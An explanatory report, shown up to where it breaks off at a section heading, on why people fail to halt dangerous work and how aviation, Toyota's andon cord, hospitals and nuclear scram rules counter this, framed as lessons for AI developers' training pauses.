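# Stop-the-line cultures and pre-authorized halt rules: how other industries counter the reluctance to stop, and what AI developers could adopt

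## Why people who could stop often carry on

Much dangerous work involves someone who could stop it. A captain can break off a landing, an operator can shut down a reactor, and a launch director can hold a countdown. Accident inquiries often find that such a person had visible signs of trouble and carried on anyway. Halt reluctance is the tendency of people who could stop an activity to let it continue despite signs of danger. Factories, airlines, nuclear plants and stock exchanges have each developed ways to counter it. It has also become a practical concern for AI developers, whose first training pauses came in 2026.

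People can stop when it turns out to have been unnecessary (a false-alarm halt) or fail to stop when stopping would have prevented harm (a missed halt). Anything that makes people more ready to stop will produce more false-alarm halts and fewer missed halts, so the aim cannot simply be to stop more often.

### The four steps of a halt

Any halt consists of a signal, a decision, the stop itself and a restart. When a thunderstorm closes in on an airport as an airliner approaches, the signal might be an echo on the weather radar or a controller's report of gusts. The decision is the captain's judgement that the weather is bad enough to give up the landing. The stop is a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. The restart is a second attempt, or the choice to wait or land elsewhere.

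People can fail to notice a problem, or notice it and still not stop. *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998) distinguishes crews who misread their situation from crews who read it correctly but choose the wrong course. Better radar helps only the crews who misread. *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum* (Barton and Sutcliffe, 2009) reports a similar finding from interviews with 28 people involved in fighting wildfires. They had to notice early warning signs to change course, but noticing was not enough. They changed course after re-evaluating what they were doing, which they tended to do when somebody voiced a concern or sought another opinion. Institutional pressure and self-interest then affected whether they acted on the re-evaluation.

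### A certain cost against a possible harm

A go-around always uses extra fuel and time, while the crash it guards against would usually not have happened. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2006) draws on a NASA study of 19 airline accidents and describes a general human tendency to accept a very small risk of catastrophe to avoid a certain minor loss. Carrying on is the right choice when the catastrophe is unlikely enough, and airlines could not operate otherwise. It becomes a problem when the person deciding gives the minor loss more weight than the organisation would want.

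People who could stop a job may have good reason to carry on, because others can see who stopped it but not the harm that stopping prevented. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is about improvement programmes in companies, but its title also describes the position of anyone who halts a job that might have gone fine. Persistence, by contrast, can earn admiration. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that participants rated decision makers who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who did not. With no earlier investment, the pattern reversed. The experiments dealt with sunk costs, not danger, so they apply to safety only by analogy, but they suggest that people who expect to look worse for stopping may be right.

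Uncertainty makes it harder to stop. Orasanu and Martin note that a crew that diverts has to justify the expense, which is harder when the situation is ambiguous. Woods, who advised the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, argues in *How to design a safety organization* (2012) that early signs of trouble are always uncertain and open to other readings. Woods adds that safety investments matter most when an organisation can least afford them, because pressure to produce wears down safety margins. Organisations listen to their safety staff after an accident, but less so as the memory fades.

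### Plans already under way

People tend to finish what they have started, even when there is no one to please. Berman and Dismukes call this plan continuation bias, a deep-rooted tendency to keep to the original plan when changed circumstances call for a new one. Their main illustration is American Airlines Flight 1420, which landed at Little Rock, Arkansas, in June 1999. The crew knew from the outset that there were storms in the area. As they approached, controllers told them of shifting winds, then gusts, heavy rain and falling visibility, in separate reports. The crew accepted a different runway to suit the wind, tried a visual approach to get down sooner, switched to an instrument approach when that failed, and landed. Under the workload, they had forgotten to arm the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft brake. The aircraft left the runway at high speed and 11 people died,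 including the captain.

The captain's death suggests that blame doesn't explain everything, since pilots risk their own lives along with their passengers' and some still press on. Berman and Dismukes offer several reasons. People who expect one situation are slower to notice cues of another. Each time pilots bend a rule and land safely, bending rules seems less risky to them. Pressing on also creates work, which uses up the attention a crew needs to judge whether the landing will succeed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning When to Stop Momentum*, which draws on research with firefighting teams, adds an organisational reason: managers measure people against the plan instead of re-examining it.

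Berman and Dismukes saw plan continuation in at least nine of the 19 accidents they studied. Orasanu and Martin looked at 37 accidents that American investigators attributed partly to crews. Tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them, and a common pattern was carrying on with the original plan. According to the reference article *Continuation Bias*, almost 75% of these errors fit that pattern. But these figures cover only accidents. They leave out crews who carried on in the same conditions and landed safely, so they cannot show how dangerous carrying on was.

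The laboratory evidence for escalation of commitment, a related idea, is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw reported that people put more money into a failing course of action when they were personally responsible for choosing it. A replication with 365 participants, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), did not find this effect; participants invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported it. Personal responsibility may well make people persist, but the claim that people are reluctant to halt should not rest on Staw's experiment.

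### The thunderstorm study at Dallas

*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) provides better evidence than crashes alone because it covers ordinary flights. Rhoda and Pawlak, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, matched weather records to the tracks of airliners arriving at Dallas on nine thunderstorm days in 1997. Of about 4,300 arriving aircraft, 1,279 met storm cells, for a total of 1,952 encounters. Crews flew through the storm in 1,310 of these encounters and turned aside in 642.

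This result became well known and was later overstated. *Affective decision making under uncertainty during a plausible aviation task* (Causse, Péran and colleagues, 2013) describes 2,000 approaches in which two crews out of three "erroneously persisted". But Rhoda and Pawlak counted encounters with weather, not approaches. Some aircraft had several encounters, and many were with light rain that no one would expect a crew to avoid. Crews flew through heavy weather (level 3 or above on the American six-level scale) in 423 of 908 encounters, a little under half, and the study did not establish that they were wrong to do so.

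Crews that met heavy weather more than 25 km from the airport flew through it 26% of the time, compared with 90% within 25 km. Detours far from the airport added very little distance on average, but aircraft that turned aside close in flew much longer paths and could lose their place in the landing sequence or have to divert. Crews were also more likely to enter heavy weather if another aircraft had used the route in the previous ten minutes (56% against 26%) or if they were running more than 15 minutes late (51% against 15%).

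These findings fit the idea that people carry on when stopping has serious downsides, but they also fit other explanations. Near the ground the crew is busier, the onboard radar picks up more clutter, and the aircraft may be too low to gauge the core of the storm. A safe landing by the aircraft just ahead is also evidence about the risk. Rhoda and Pawlak say that nobody can know the reasons without asking the pilots. The finding about late flights is the hardest to explain in these other ways, since a delayed flight faces the same storm as a punctual one. But the counts behind that comparison do not match the study's totals for encounters near the airport, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

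Later work has not contradicted these findings. *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace above Memphis, Tennessee* (Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak, 2002) cites several studies in which airliners frequently entered storms at low altitude near their destinations. Lin and Balakrishnan (2013) make the milder claim that pilots typically avoid hazardous weather but some fly into severe cells.

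### How blame moves the threshold

A small calculation shows how sensible people can stop too late. Suppose an organisation loses 2 units from a halt and 100 from a disaster. If carrying on has a chance *p* of ending in disaster, and a halt would prevent it, the expected loss is 100*p* from carrying on and 2 from stopping. The organisation should stop once *p* exceeds 2%.

Most halts at that level will look like mistakes afterwards, because about 98 of every 100 halts called at exactly 2% will be false alarms. They are still barely worth calling, since the losses from the 100 halts total 200, the same as the losses from the two disasters they prevent.

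The threshold changes when the decision belongs to an employee whose managers assign her 10 units of blame for a false-alarm halt and 40 for a missed halt. Her expected blame is 10(1 − *p*) if she stops and 40*p* if she carries on, so stopping is better for her only when *p* exceeds 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. When *p* is between 2% and 20%, she will carry on although her employer would be better off if she stopped. At 10%, for instance, the organisation loses 10 on average if she carries on, but would lose only 2 if she stopped.

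| Blame for a false-alarm halt | Blame for a missed halt | She stops when the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 1 | 40 | about 2.4% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 490 | 2% |
| 0 | 40 | 0% |

Cutting the blame for a false alarm from 10 to 1 would bring her threshold for stopping close to 2%. Removing that blame entirely would go too far, because she would then stop at any chance of disaster, however slight. Punishing missed halts harder, the natural response after an accident, has less effect. Raising the blame for a missed halt from 40 to 90 only lowers her threshold to 10%, and the blame would have to rise to 490 to lower it to 2%. The organisation could also write the 2% threshold into a fixed rule. Her fear of blame would then no longer matter, provided that she has no say in whether the rule applies.

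Medicine has used similar reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. They derived two thresholds, because a doctor who is unsure can also order a test.

The example leaves out several things, including any such middle course for the employee. It also assumes that she knows *p*, when she actually has only a signal that may itself be unclear. Say a warning appears in 90% of dangerous runs and in 10% of safe ones. If one run in 100 is dangerous, the warning means a chance of about 8%, and she should stop. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the same warning means a chance of about 0.9%, and she should not. Two honest people could disagree about how common dangerous runs are without ever settling it. A fixed rule has the same difficulty, because whoever writes it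 must base it on the warning rather than the unknown chance.

The example also assumes that managers can tell a false alarm from an averted disaster, which they often cannot. If every halt brings blame of 10, justified or not, the employee's threshold rises to 25%. The cost of a halt, fixed at 2 in the example, actually depends on how long the work stays stopped and how hard it is to restart. Finally, the employee cares only about blame, which was plainly not true of the captain at Little Rock.

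### Four positions

People who want to improve on this disagree about which part to change. Orasanu and Martin, using a distinction from the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener, contrast mechanical safeguards such as interlocks, which may be more reliable, with behavioural ones such as training and checklists, which adapt better to the unexpected. Much of the disagreement among the following positions is about this trade-off between reliability and adaptability.

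- Remove the blame: promise people that nobody will punish them for a false-alarm halt, as Toyota does for assembly workers who pull the andon cord to call for help.
- Assign authority and duty: name the people who may stop the work and oblige them to do so, as nuclear plants do with reactor operators, so that a halt is part of the job and not an act of nerve.
- Make the halt automatic: fix the triggering condition in advance, as stock exchanges do for steep falls in prices, so that nobody has to choose at the time.
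- Leave it to judgement: let those in charge decide when the moment comes, on the ground, which AI developers have argued, that nobody can write the right condition beforehand.

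## Making a stop free of blame: Toyota's andon cord

The case for removing blame comes mostly from Toyota, which has used andon systems since the 1950s. The worker's call for help, made with a cord or a button, also stops that part of the line if nobody solves the problem in time. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer most closely associated with Toyota's production methods, taught that every factory has problems and that managers who report none are unaware of them. "No problem is a problem" was Ohno's way of putting it, according to Jeffrey Liker, an emeritus professor at the University of Michigan and author of several books on Toyota, in an interview for Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024). Ohno also thought that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad, as Miller recounts in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*

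The economic argument is that a fault costs less to fix where it occurs. Toyota UK acknowledges that stopping looks expensive but says it saves time in the long run, because the defective part never reaches a finished car. Other carmakers have had to fix faults later. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed rework, and that a bad enough backlog meant having to "stop the main plant" to clear it. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) concludes that a factory loses either seconds by dealing with faults immediately or weeks by dealing with them later.

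Workers don't see the choice that way unless someone changes the consequences for them. A worker who pulls the cord lights a lamp showing their station number and brings a supervisor over, while one who lets the fault pass goes home at the same time and hears no more about it. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* calls this "arithmetic", and the same lopsided blame makes pilots and plant operators carry on. Mark Graban, the consultant and former General Motors engineer who runs the blog, thinks the remedy is psychological safety, the belief that one can speak candidly at work without fear of punishment. Graban (2024), in *Psychological Safety*, adds that speaking up must also lead to something, or people stop bothering even when they aren't afraid. He doubts that an order to speak up can replace either condition. Airlines' no-fault go-around policies and the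 legal idea of just culture rest on similar reasoning.

Toyota also had to work to make people feel safe stopping the line. Fujio Cho, the first president of its plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, told Liker that his biggest surprise in America was finding workers afraid to pull the cord. Cho went to the shop floor every day to tell them they would not get into trouble. A Toyota retiree later told Graban that pressure not to stop the line returned once Americans were running the plant. Liker thinks the culture there has strengthened and weakened several times, as Japanese trainers went home and rival firms hired away the managers those trainers had taught.

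### What happens when a worker pulls the cord

Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* draws on a handbook by Liker and David Meier, a former Toyota manager, to correct popular accounts, which often have one worker stopping an entire Toyota factory. The usual sequence is as follows.

1. The worker pulls the cord. A chime or tune sounds, a yellow light comes on, and a signboard shows which workstation needs help.
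2. The line keeps moving while a team leader hurries over. They have perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the car reaches the "fixed position", the point at which one complete job ends.
3. If they solve the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Most pulls end this way.
4. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position.
5. Only one segment of the line stops. Small stocks of part-built cars between segments, worth no more than about ten minutes of work in total, keep the next segments supplied.

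Toyota UK's description of its Burnaston plant has the entire line pausing, so either the layout differs there or the company is simplifying.

The short delay gives the leader a chance to avoid a stop. This matters because a stopped segment restarts one car after another, like traffic at a green light. The delay also means that when the line does stop, workers all along it are between tasks, since interrupting them halfway through could cause new faults.

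The andon cord works only if somebody is free to respond. Liker describes a typical group at Toyota as 20 to 25 workers with four team leaders, who are experienced workers with extra training. On any day, two of the leaders build cars and the other two answer calls. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* quotes Ohno's instruction to support staff: "Once the andon flashes, start moving." Takehiko Harada, who recorded the instruction, warned managers against giving team leaders routine production work whenever no lights were flashing. He said they should use that time to find out why the earlier calls happened.

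Team leaders can look idle, which makes them an obvious target for savings. In 2019 an employee at a West Virginia factory of Hino Motors, a truck maker in the Toyota group, wrote in an online review that the factory was so short-staffed that team leaders were usually covering a workstation themselves. Liker and Meier advise companies not to introduce line stops until they have people to answer the calls.

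### Pull counts at Toyota and Ford

Published counts of cord pulls at the Georgetown plant differ widely. Miller cites 5,000 pulls a day from the plant's online tour, at an output of 2,000 vehicles a day. BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* (2007) gives 2,000 pulls a week. Assuming a five-day week and the same output, the first figure works out to 2.5 pulls per vehicle and the second to one pull for every five vehicles.

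The twelvefold gap between the two figures is too large to be ordinary variation, so they probably count different things. According to the tour, workers pull the cord whenever they fall behind, have trouble with parts or need any other help. BBC News described the cord as a way of stopping the line but did not define its count, which may cover only stops or only part of the plant. Toyota's own figure of 5,000 a day is therefore the better one for calls for help, but it is not a count of stops.

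BBC News contrasted Georgetown with Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, where workers pulled the cord only twice a week. It blamed the low number on "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. The gap is very large whichever count is used for Toyota, and Dearborn is unlikely to have had a thousandth as many problems. The idea was not new to Ford. A 1931 book describes workers at its River Rouge complex, also in Dearborn, stopping conveyors with an overhead cord, and Ford expected them to do so.

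Liker, who visited the Dearborn truck plant before it opened, calls the BBC's explanation superficial. The plant's managers had worked with former Toyota employees for a couple of years and had recruited team leaders months early to train them. Then Ford laid off workers elsewhere in the complex, and seniority rules let hundreds of them take the jobs of people the plant had just trained. Ford's finance staff had meanwhile made the team-leader role conditional on Dearborn outperforming a Kentucky plant that built the same trucks without team leaders. Dearborn's launch went badly, Kentucky did better, and Ford dropped the role. Liker believes the original plan would have worked but admits that this is impossible to prove.

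This is one man's recollection, though he was well placed to know. If it is right, Dearborn's workers had little reason to pull the cord even if they trusted their managers, because few people who knew how to respond were left. Graban recently read about sixty online reviews by workers at three Ford plants and found the old language still in use. "Will do whatever to keep that line running," one wrote in June 2026. Graban says the sample is too small and unsystematic to establish how the plants operate.

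### Two plants at General Motors

The natural objection to removing blame is that workers will stop the line all the time. General Motors had long had this reason not to give workers a cord. According to a radio documentary quoted on inks, a link-sharing site, its managers believed that workers who could stop the line would do so constantly, so the company's cardinal rule was never to stop it.

General Motors closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. Two years later the site reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture in which Toyota ran production. About 85% of the workers it hired had worked for General Motors at Fremont. The plant was a good test of General Motors' fear that line stops would paralyze production. For *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, Adler (1992) interviewed managers, workers and union officials there. Gary Convis, who ran manufacturing, estimated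 about 100 cord pulls a day on the final assembly line and about 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. That is about 6% of an eight-hour shift, a real loss of production time but far from paralysis. Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. Absenteeism averaged 2.5% over the first four years, down from about 25% under General Motors.

The cord was only one of many changes at NUMMI, which also had job rotation, work standards that teams set for themselves, and a promise to avoid layoffs, which it kept when sales of one model fell sharply in 1988. The work was also harder. Adler reports that an experienced worker was busy for about 57 seconds of every minute, compared with 45 under General Motors. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* argues from the union side that Toyota's system makes jobs more repetitive and wears people out. Workers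 could get some relief by pulling the cord when they fell behind, but this also showed everyone who had fallen behind.

Blame could also return. Bob Silva, a team leader from a dissident union faction, told Adler that supervisors had begun rushing over to restart the line by pulling the cord again, sometimes without asking what was wrong. Silva suspected that staff upstairs were calculating who caused the most downtime. Adler's later interviews suggested that this was a temporary lapse.

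General Motors tried the same approach at Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, in 1987. The plant had signboards and chimes like NUMMI's, and its workers could also stop the line. A few months later, the plant manager chastised them in a letter for stopping it so often, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State's Two Car Plants* (1990). The newspaper found that 85% of NUMMI's cars passed final inspection without repairs over 13 months. At Van Nuys, the figure was about 35% for one month in 1989, according to a leaked audit.

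The letter cannot explain all of that difference. Van Nuys built different cars, with a chronic brake-line fault, and had 24 robots to NUMMI's 220. Its workers also had more to lose from cooperating. Lean Blog's *What GM Failed to Learn from NUMMI* (2015) recounts that they had never gone through a closure, and that the new system threatened a quarter of their jobs and weakened their seniority rights. Still, the comparison shows that a company can install the equipment and announce the right to stop, then undo both with a single letter.

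It also shows why pull counts are hard to interpret. Convis treated a gradual fall in pulls at NUMMI as a sign of improving quality, while most observers have taken the low count at Dearborn as a sign that workers were not reporting problems. Both readings may be correct, as Ohno pointed out about the line that never stops. Distinguishing between them requires an independent measure of faults, such as the share of cars that need repair.

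### How much is due to the cheapness of the stop

Toyota's andon system makes calling for a stop unusually cheap, and this may matter as much to the company's results as the absence of blame, which supporters usually credit. In the earlier example, a halt that cost 2 units was worth calling when the chance of disaster was above 2%. If a call costs only 0.1 units on average, because most calls end without a stop, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A worker who doesn't fear blame and calls for help at any doubt is then doing almost exactly what the employer wants. The same behaviour would be wasteful if each call cost 2 units, because a call made at a 0.1% chance of disaster would avoid an expected loss of only 0.1 units.

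Workers also make only a small part of the decision to stop the line. A worker who pulls the cord is only asking for help, and the line then stops automatically unless somebody solves the problem first. This is a default halt, meaning that activity stops unless someone shows that it may continue. Because Toyota's system is partly an automatic rule, its record is at most partial evidence for removing blame.

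Quick answers also make it easier to treat false alarms fairly. On an assembly line, the leader can usually look at the part and know within a minute whether the worker was right. Because workers pull the cord so often, they soon learn how their leaders react, including when a worker has been wrong twice in a row. Someone who might halt a project once in a career can rely only on the promise that they won't be blamed.

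Stops at the top of a company have none of these advantages. In 2010 Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, wrote in the Washington Post that "I pulled the andon cord for our company", in a passage that The Systems Thinker reprinted. He had suspended production of eight models at five North American plants because of sticking accelerator pedals. Unlike a pull of the cord on the line, this decision was slow, expensive and very public, and it concerned a fault in cars that customers were already driving.

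### Hospital alerts and the surgeon's script

Hospitals have borrowed the idea, but some take more care than others over how they respond. At Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle, staff use "patient safety alerts" to report a problem or risk as soon as they see it, so that colleagues can resolve it and prevent a repeat. A reader's comment on Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* compares these alerts to Toyota's line stops. Graban has seen a hospital send its "stop the line" alerts to an email inbox or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. Neither account shows whether the alerts reduced harm to patients.

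There is firmer medical evidence on one factor, the attitude of the person in charge. Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 55 medical students, reported in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014). They first taught the students on a simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 of the students with scripted lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The surgeon then told each student to cut the tissue without burning it first.

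The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). The two groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or level of training.

A few sentences from a superior therefore made a very large difference, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from encouragement rather than discouragement. The mistake also clearly broke a rule the students had just learned, whereas most of the hard cases involve ambiguous signs. The trial shows that a leader's manner can prevent missed halts, but because the surgeon was wrong every time, it cannot show how many unnecessary halts the same manner might cause.

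Other medical research has mostly tried to change how junior staff behave. A literature review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which training led interns and residents to speak up more often, and three in which more participants felt able to speak up after training. The influences on behaviour it lists include how safe and how useful people think speaking up is, which are similar to Graban's two conditions. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a simulation study with obstetricians, criticises this research for teaching subordinates to be braver while neglecting what leaders do to keep them quiet. Leaders seem to have room for improvement, since 36% of the trainee anaesthetists surveyed in *The role of communication in the operating theatre* agreed that their leaders encouraged them to report incidents and 32% disagreed.

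### Test-rigging at Daihatsu

The most awkward evidence comes from Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars. In April 2023 it admitted rigging side-collision tests. An independent committee then found 174 more irregularities in 64 models, including falsified results. Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest dated from 1989 and that they became more common from 2014. Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it had developed. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) said that checks had since found the vehicles compliant, with one possible exception involving whether doors unlocked after a side collision. Toyota knew of no resulting accidents.

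By the investigators' account, Daihatsu staff seem to have had no equivalent of the andon cord. The committee's chair, the lawyer Makoto Kaiami, said that staff were under such pressure to deliver that they "couldn't report issues further up the chain of command", according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* quotes him describing the prevailing attitude as "No failure can be forgiven". The committee's report, as quoted by Top Gear Philippines, described an environment in which front-line staff could not ask for help when they needed it. GoAuto (2024) reported that few Daihatsu executives ever visited the sites.

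The case suggests that a company can be famous for blame-free stops in one kind of work while people in another part of its group are afraid to report a failed test. It is not evidence that the cord fails on an assembly line, because the wrongdoing took place in certification, the testing a model must pass before it goes on sale. Kaiami also did not hold Toyota responsible. In a second case, engineers at Hino falsified emissions data over some 20 years, and investigators blamed a lack of "psychological safety", according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

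Certification lacks most of what makes it easy to pull the andon cord on an assembly line. Toyota Times, the company's news site, describes certification lead times of 300 to 800 days, with nearly half of that time spent waiting or redoing work, and says nobody has a grasp of the whole process. A tester who stops may delay a launch, and no team leader will settle the matter within a minute. Falsification makes stopping harder still, because someone who has altered a result has to confess to misconduct to raise the problem, and a promise not to punish people for stopping does not cover misconduct.

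The committee blamed rigid schedules and managers who knew too little about the work, as well as fear. AFP quotes its finding that deceptions "would not be detected" even if they occurred. Toyota, which found irregularities in its own certification work in 2024, has responded by having managers visit the places where certification happens and act on problems on the spot. In-house inspectors now audit the work, and outside auditors check the inspectors.

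## Authority and duty to stop: nuclear reactor operators

An operator in an American nuclear plant can shut down the reactor without anyone's permission, whereas a Toyota worker who pulls the cord is asking for help, and a team leader can still keep the line moving. Pressing the scram buttons sends neutron-absorbing control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. An operator who doesn't do this when the reactor is in danger is at fault.

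The case for a duty to stop is that it makes stopping expected, whereas a promise not to blame people only makes it acceptable. Someone who carries on then has to explain that decision too. In the earlier example, the employee's threshold for stopping depended on how much she would be blamed for a false-alarm halt compared with a missed one. A duty reduces the blame for an unnecessary scram, because it is part of the job, and increases the blame for a missed one, because operators can lose their licence over it. It also settles who must act when several people in a control room might each wait for someone else.

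### One person to stop, several to start

Congress decided in 1954 that the government should license reactor operators. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had argued that plant owners should train and monitor their own staff. Senator John Bricker replied that "pulling the wrong lever" might concern the public as well as the company, according to *Operator Licensing History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has since taken over the licensing.

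The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* allows only licensed operators to work the controls that directly change a reactor's power, and only senior licence holders to direct those operators. The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* adds that a licensed operator "shall be present at the controls at all times" while the reactor runs, with a senior operator in the control room. These rules keep a qualified person within reach of the scram (emergency shutdown) buttons. Plants state the duty to press them in their own procedures.

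Niagara Mohawk's *Administrative Procedure AP-4.0* (1991), written for the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State, lists among an ordinary reactor operator's duties "Shuts down the reactor when the safety of the reactor is in jeopardy". The operator must also shut it down when a reading passes the point at which the automatic system should have acted but the system has not done so. The chief operator has the same duty, and the shift supervisor must order a shutdown in the same circumstances. The procedure cites ANSI/ANS-3.2, an industry standard on running nuclear plants. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a committee whose members had mostly worked in reactor operation wrote the first version of the standard, and the regulator endorsed an early draft.

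At Nine Mile Point, the same reactor operator needed the chief operator's agreement to change the reactor's power in any other way, and starting the reactor required the plant manager's approval. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, used to train its inspectors, describes a similar pattern across the industry. Outside an emergency, a supervisor must approve every change that affects the chain reaction, and a second licensed operator should check it. But plants expect all licensed operators to take conservative action, "including manual scram", when the reactor behaves abnormally.

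The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows why operators should have more freedom to shut down a reactor than to override its safety systems. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and used their authority to cut its flow to a trickle. An unnecessary shutdown usually loses the company some electricity, but turning off the cooling by mistake can destroy the core.

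### How a manual scram backs up the automatic system

Reactors also scram automatically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* describes a common design in which sensors for pressure, water level and other conditions feed two sets of trip channels. The reactor scrams when at least one channel in each set trips, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a scram nor prevent one. The operator covers cases where danger builds up before any reading reaches its trip point, or where the automatic system itself fails.

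The second of these happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983. Water in a steam generator fell low enough to trigger an automatic scram signal, but both of the circuit breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stayed closed. The operators saw that the reactor was still running and scrammed it by hand about half a minute later. The manual signal worked because it also reached the breakers through a second coil, which the automatic signal did not use. Investigators later found that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had scrammed the reactor by hand at almost the same moment.

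Salem is good evidence for keeping a person at the controls, but weaker evidence on reluctance to halt. The operators could see that the system had signaled for a scram and that none had happened, so they had little to weigh. The NRC's *Issue 75* lists the 16 parts of its follow-up to the equipment failure, which covered the reliability of trip systems and the NRC's own role in decisions to restart reactors.

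An operator can stop a reactor only if the shutdown equipment also works. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in June 1980, operators reduced a reactor to 35% power and pressed both scram buttons. All 185 control rods should have gone fully in, but many did not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* treats the event as one of a class that regulators had been arguing about for more than a decade.

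The authority to shut down a reactor doesn't help if operators don't realise they should use it. *Grand Gulf* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how operators at a Mississippi plant investigated a faulty control system in June 2016 while the reactor's power swung up and down by more than 10%. The reactor had met a longstanding criterion for immediate shutdown, but the operators didn't recognise this. The event did no harm, but the NRC sent a special inspection team after this and two other lapses.

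### Limits written in advance

Each plant's licence comes with technical specifications, which are written limits on how the plant may run, so operators do not have to rely on judgement alone. The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from an NRC training manual, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and that figure becomes the legal limit.

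Most of these limits are limiting conditions for operation, which set out the equipment and performance a plant needs to keep running. An NRC letter to plant owners explains that they mostly protect redundancy by requiring every duplicate of a safety component to work. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps and needs only one. If one breaks, the reactor still has enough cooling, but a second failure would leave it with none. The plant must shut down or follow a remedy listed in the specifications, usually within a set time. Under one plant's specifications, published by the NRC, a reactor in a situation the listed remedies don't cover must go at once to hot shutdown, where the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot. It must reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours unless staff correct the problem.

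This is a default halt, like the fixed-position stop on Toyota's line, but with hours or days to solve the problem instead of seconds. Anyone who wants to keep the reactor running has to repair the broken pump or find a permitted remedy before time runs out, so the people on shift don't have to argue that the pump is dangerous.

Safety limits are stricter and apply to conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that could damage the barriers holding in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a limit, it must shut down, and the owner must notify the NRC and investigate the cause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, "Operation must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission." Managers who are losing money while the reactor is idle therefore cannot restart it on their own judgment that the problem is solved.

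| Trigger | Required response | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|
| An operator judges the reactor to be in danger, or the automatic system fails to act | The operator scrams the reactor | The plant's own approval, such as the plant manager's at Nine Mile Point |
| The plant does not meet a limiting condition | Shut down or follow a listed remedy | The plant meets the condition again |
| The reactor exceeds a safety limit | Shut down | The NRC authorises it |

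The NRC's newer rules for commercial plants, known as Part 53 and in force in 2026, keep much of this structure. Under *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant that does not meet a limiting condition must still shut down or follow a permitted remedy. It must also shut down after an earthquake stronger than a set level, and before restarting, the owner must show the NRC that essential equipment is undamaged or repaired. Part 53 also allows for plants designed to cope with accidents without help from operators. Operators at these plants work under a general licence, but they must still be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed.

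The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* allows a plant covered by Part 53 to depart from its licence in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly do as well. A senior operator, or a generally licensed operator at the simpler plants, must approve the departure first.

### Fewer scrams

American reactors scram far less often than they used to. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to improve its own standards, calculated that unplanned automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) counted 92 scrams, including manual ones, at the country's roughly 100 reactors in 2000.

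As with cord pulls at car plants, a low count could mean that little is going wrong or that operators are reluctant to stop. The fall in automatic scrams is more reassuring because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to press a button. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes 20 more years of improving performance and credits the companies' safety culture, the NRC and INPO. None of these figures shows how often operators should have scrammed a reactor but did not.

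### The dispute over counting manual scrams
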